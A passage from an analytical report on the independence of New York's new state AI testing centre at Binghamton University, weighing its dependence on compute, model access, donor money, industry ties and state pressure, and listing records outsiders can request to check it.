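The centre will use Empire AI, the New York universities' shared computing programme. Empire AI's budget has grown to $500 million, about $340 million of it public and $160 million private, according to ABC Color's *Nueva York crea el primer centro estatal de EE.UU* (2026). The governor calls its newest machine the most powerful academic research computer in the country, in a statement reprinted in EIN Presswire's *Expanding Access to Academic Research*. Binghamton University's *Binghamton receives largest academic gift in University history to establish AI center* (2026) reports that the university had ten projects approved on an earlier machine by February. But Binghamton has not said in its published answers how much computing time the new centre will get.

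#### Legal powers and publication

Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* warns that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, and that New York's RAISE Act will not give it access to unreleased models. This is slightly too pessimistic, because the centre can also pay to test released models and download open-weight ones. It will still need a company's consent to test a model before release. Illinois has a similar law starting in January 2027 that requires independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

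The centre's formal role will be advisory. The Paypers reports that it will help a new state office, DIGIT, review companies' safety frameworks. Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026), quoting Politico, says only that Hochul's office hopes the researchers will examine the frameworks. Companies that break the law can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the centre cannot impose these fines. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) explains that a new unit will lead the attorney general's enforcement of the Act.

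Binghamton's published answers do not cover whether the state, a donor or a company can delay publication of the centre's findings or edit them, which is the most important omission for an outside evaluator.

### Applying the test to Binghamton

In the table, "secured" means that no party the centre is likely to study can easily withdraw the resource. "Exposed" means that at least one such party could withdraw it or use it to pressure the centre, and "undisclosed" means that the centre's published account doesn't show which applies.

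| Dependency | Mark | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Secured | Universities and the state, not AI developers, supply it |
| Model access | Exposed | Developers can refuse access to closed models |
| Money | Exposed | One donor-led gift pays for much of the work |
| Careers | Undisclosed | No published rules on company ties |
| Protection | Exposed | The state funds the centre, runs its host and asks for its advice |

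Compute is the centre's greatest strength. If a developer suspended the centre's accounts, its researchers could still study open-weight models on Empire AI. The January announcement names universities, research institutes and philanthropists as Empire AI's members and backers, but no AI developer. But the centre has no obvious second supplier of compute, and Binghamton University's *AI Responsibility and Research* lists "maintaining integration" with Empire AI among the centre's main aims.

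The centre has no better access to models than other universities. Its size and the governor's support may help it negotiate, but UK AISI had both advantages and still missed several models. The state could help by legally requiring developers to give independent testers access. News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026) reports that Hochul plans to propose further AI safety laws, but does not mention access among them.

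The centre's money and compute are also less separate than they look, because Secunda both leads the donor group and chairs Empire AI's board. There is no evidence that he has tried to influence the research, and Bloomberg LP does not build frontier models. But a dispute between him and the centre could affect two of its five dependencies at once. Ordinary measures of funding concentration would not show this overlap.

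Secunda made an earlier $5 million donation to Binghamton conditional on Empire AI's approval in the state budget, according to Pipe Dream's *BU to establish ‘Institute for AI and Society’*. That condition placed no limit on research, but it is a good reason to ask whether the $30 million also comes with conditions, and whether it arrives all at once or in yearly instalments.

Careers get the mark "undisclosed" because the centre welcomes industry partners but has published no rules on consulting, shares or future jobs. In November it held an invitation-only meeting for researchers, officials and companies. Binghamton University's *Fall Summit* says the centre's own funds, Secunda and the state paid for the meeting. Meeting companies is useful, but a public register should show whether any of them later fund or employ the centre's staff. It could also include older ties, such as Wing's work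 as a senior research executive at Microsoft until 2017, which is too long ago for most journals' disclosure rules to cover.

Protection is the hardest to judge. Tenured professors at other universities would keep their jobs if the centre closed, so they are safer than FHI's staff were, but people hired with the gift might not be. The state has more ways to apply pressure than any company: it runs the host university, pays for most of Empire AI and can ask the centre to review companies' plans. It has already attached one condition to its capital funding for the centre, that Binghamton use SUNY's name and logo more prominently, though this is harmless to research.

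Hochul also has a political interest in the results. She launched the centre with a promise not to "take AI companies at their word". A report that a leading model is dangerous would suit her, but a report that the RAISE Act misses most serious incidents would not. The state's response to the second kind of report would be a much better test of the centre's independence.

Federal pressure could reach the centre through its members. Columbia and Cornell, where the two interim directors work, both settled with the Trump administration in 2025 to recover frozen research money. Neither dispute was about AI, but a professor at either university might hesitate to publish something that could start another dispute.

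### Documents to request

An outsider can answer many of these questions from a small set of documents.

| Document | What to look for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Gift agreements, including for large gifts elsewhere in the university | Payment dates, conditions, the donor's role in appointments | The donor can stop payments at will or help to choose staff |
| Access contracts for models and compute | Notice period, reasons for suspension, the right to keep results | The supplier can end access without a reason |
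| Publication clauses in grants, access contracts and job contracts | Who sees drafts, for how long, and what they can remove | Publication needs consent, or the review has no deadline |
| Disclosure registers | Ties of staff, directors and advisers, with dates, amounts and recusals | The register leaves out directors, shares or job offers |
| A record of unwelcome findings | Every evaluation started, its result, its publication date and any changes requested | The record lists only published work |

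A test of a centre's independence starts with its gift agreements, because they can give donors powers that a press release would not reveal. In 2018 George Mason University, a public university in Virginia, released past agreements that had given donors, including the Charles Koch Foundation, a role in choosing or assessing some professors. The university's president admitted that some of the agreements fell short of standards of academic independence. In 2019 Virginia's supreme court ruled that the state's freedom of information law did not cover the university's fundraising foundation, which had handled the gifts.

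Binghamton is a public university, so anyone can request its records under New York's Freedom of Information Law. The university has five business days to supply the documents, refuse, or acknowledge the request and give a likely date. It may withhold trade secrets, and a separate foundation could argue that the law does not apply to it. Private universities such as Columbia generally fall outside the law, so a request to Binghamton may not reveal their professors' agreements with companies. The centre could avoid this problem by requiring members to publish such agreements.

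The record of unwelcome findings takes the longest to build and is the best evidence. It should list each evaluation when the work starts, as medical registries do for trials, so that readers can see which results never came out. A record with no unwelcome findings proves little at first. Suppose, though, that independent teams find a serious fault in 30 per cent of similar tests. The chance that a centre just as capable would find none in ten separate tests is:

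0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03

A centre with such a record should explain it. The centre may have tested unusually safe systems or used weak tests, or somebody may have held results back. The record should also show who disliked each finding, because a centre that criticises only companies may still fear its donors, its university or the state.
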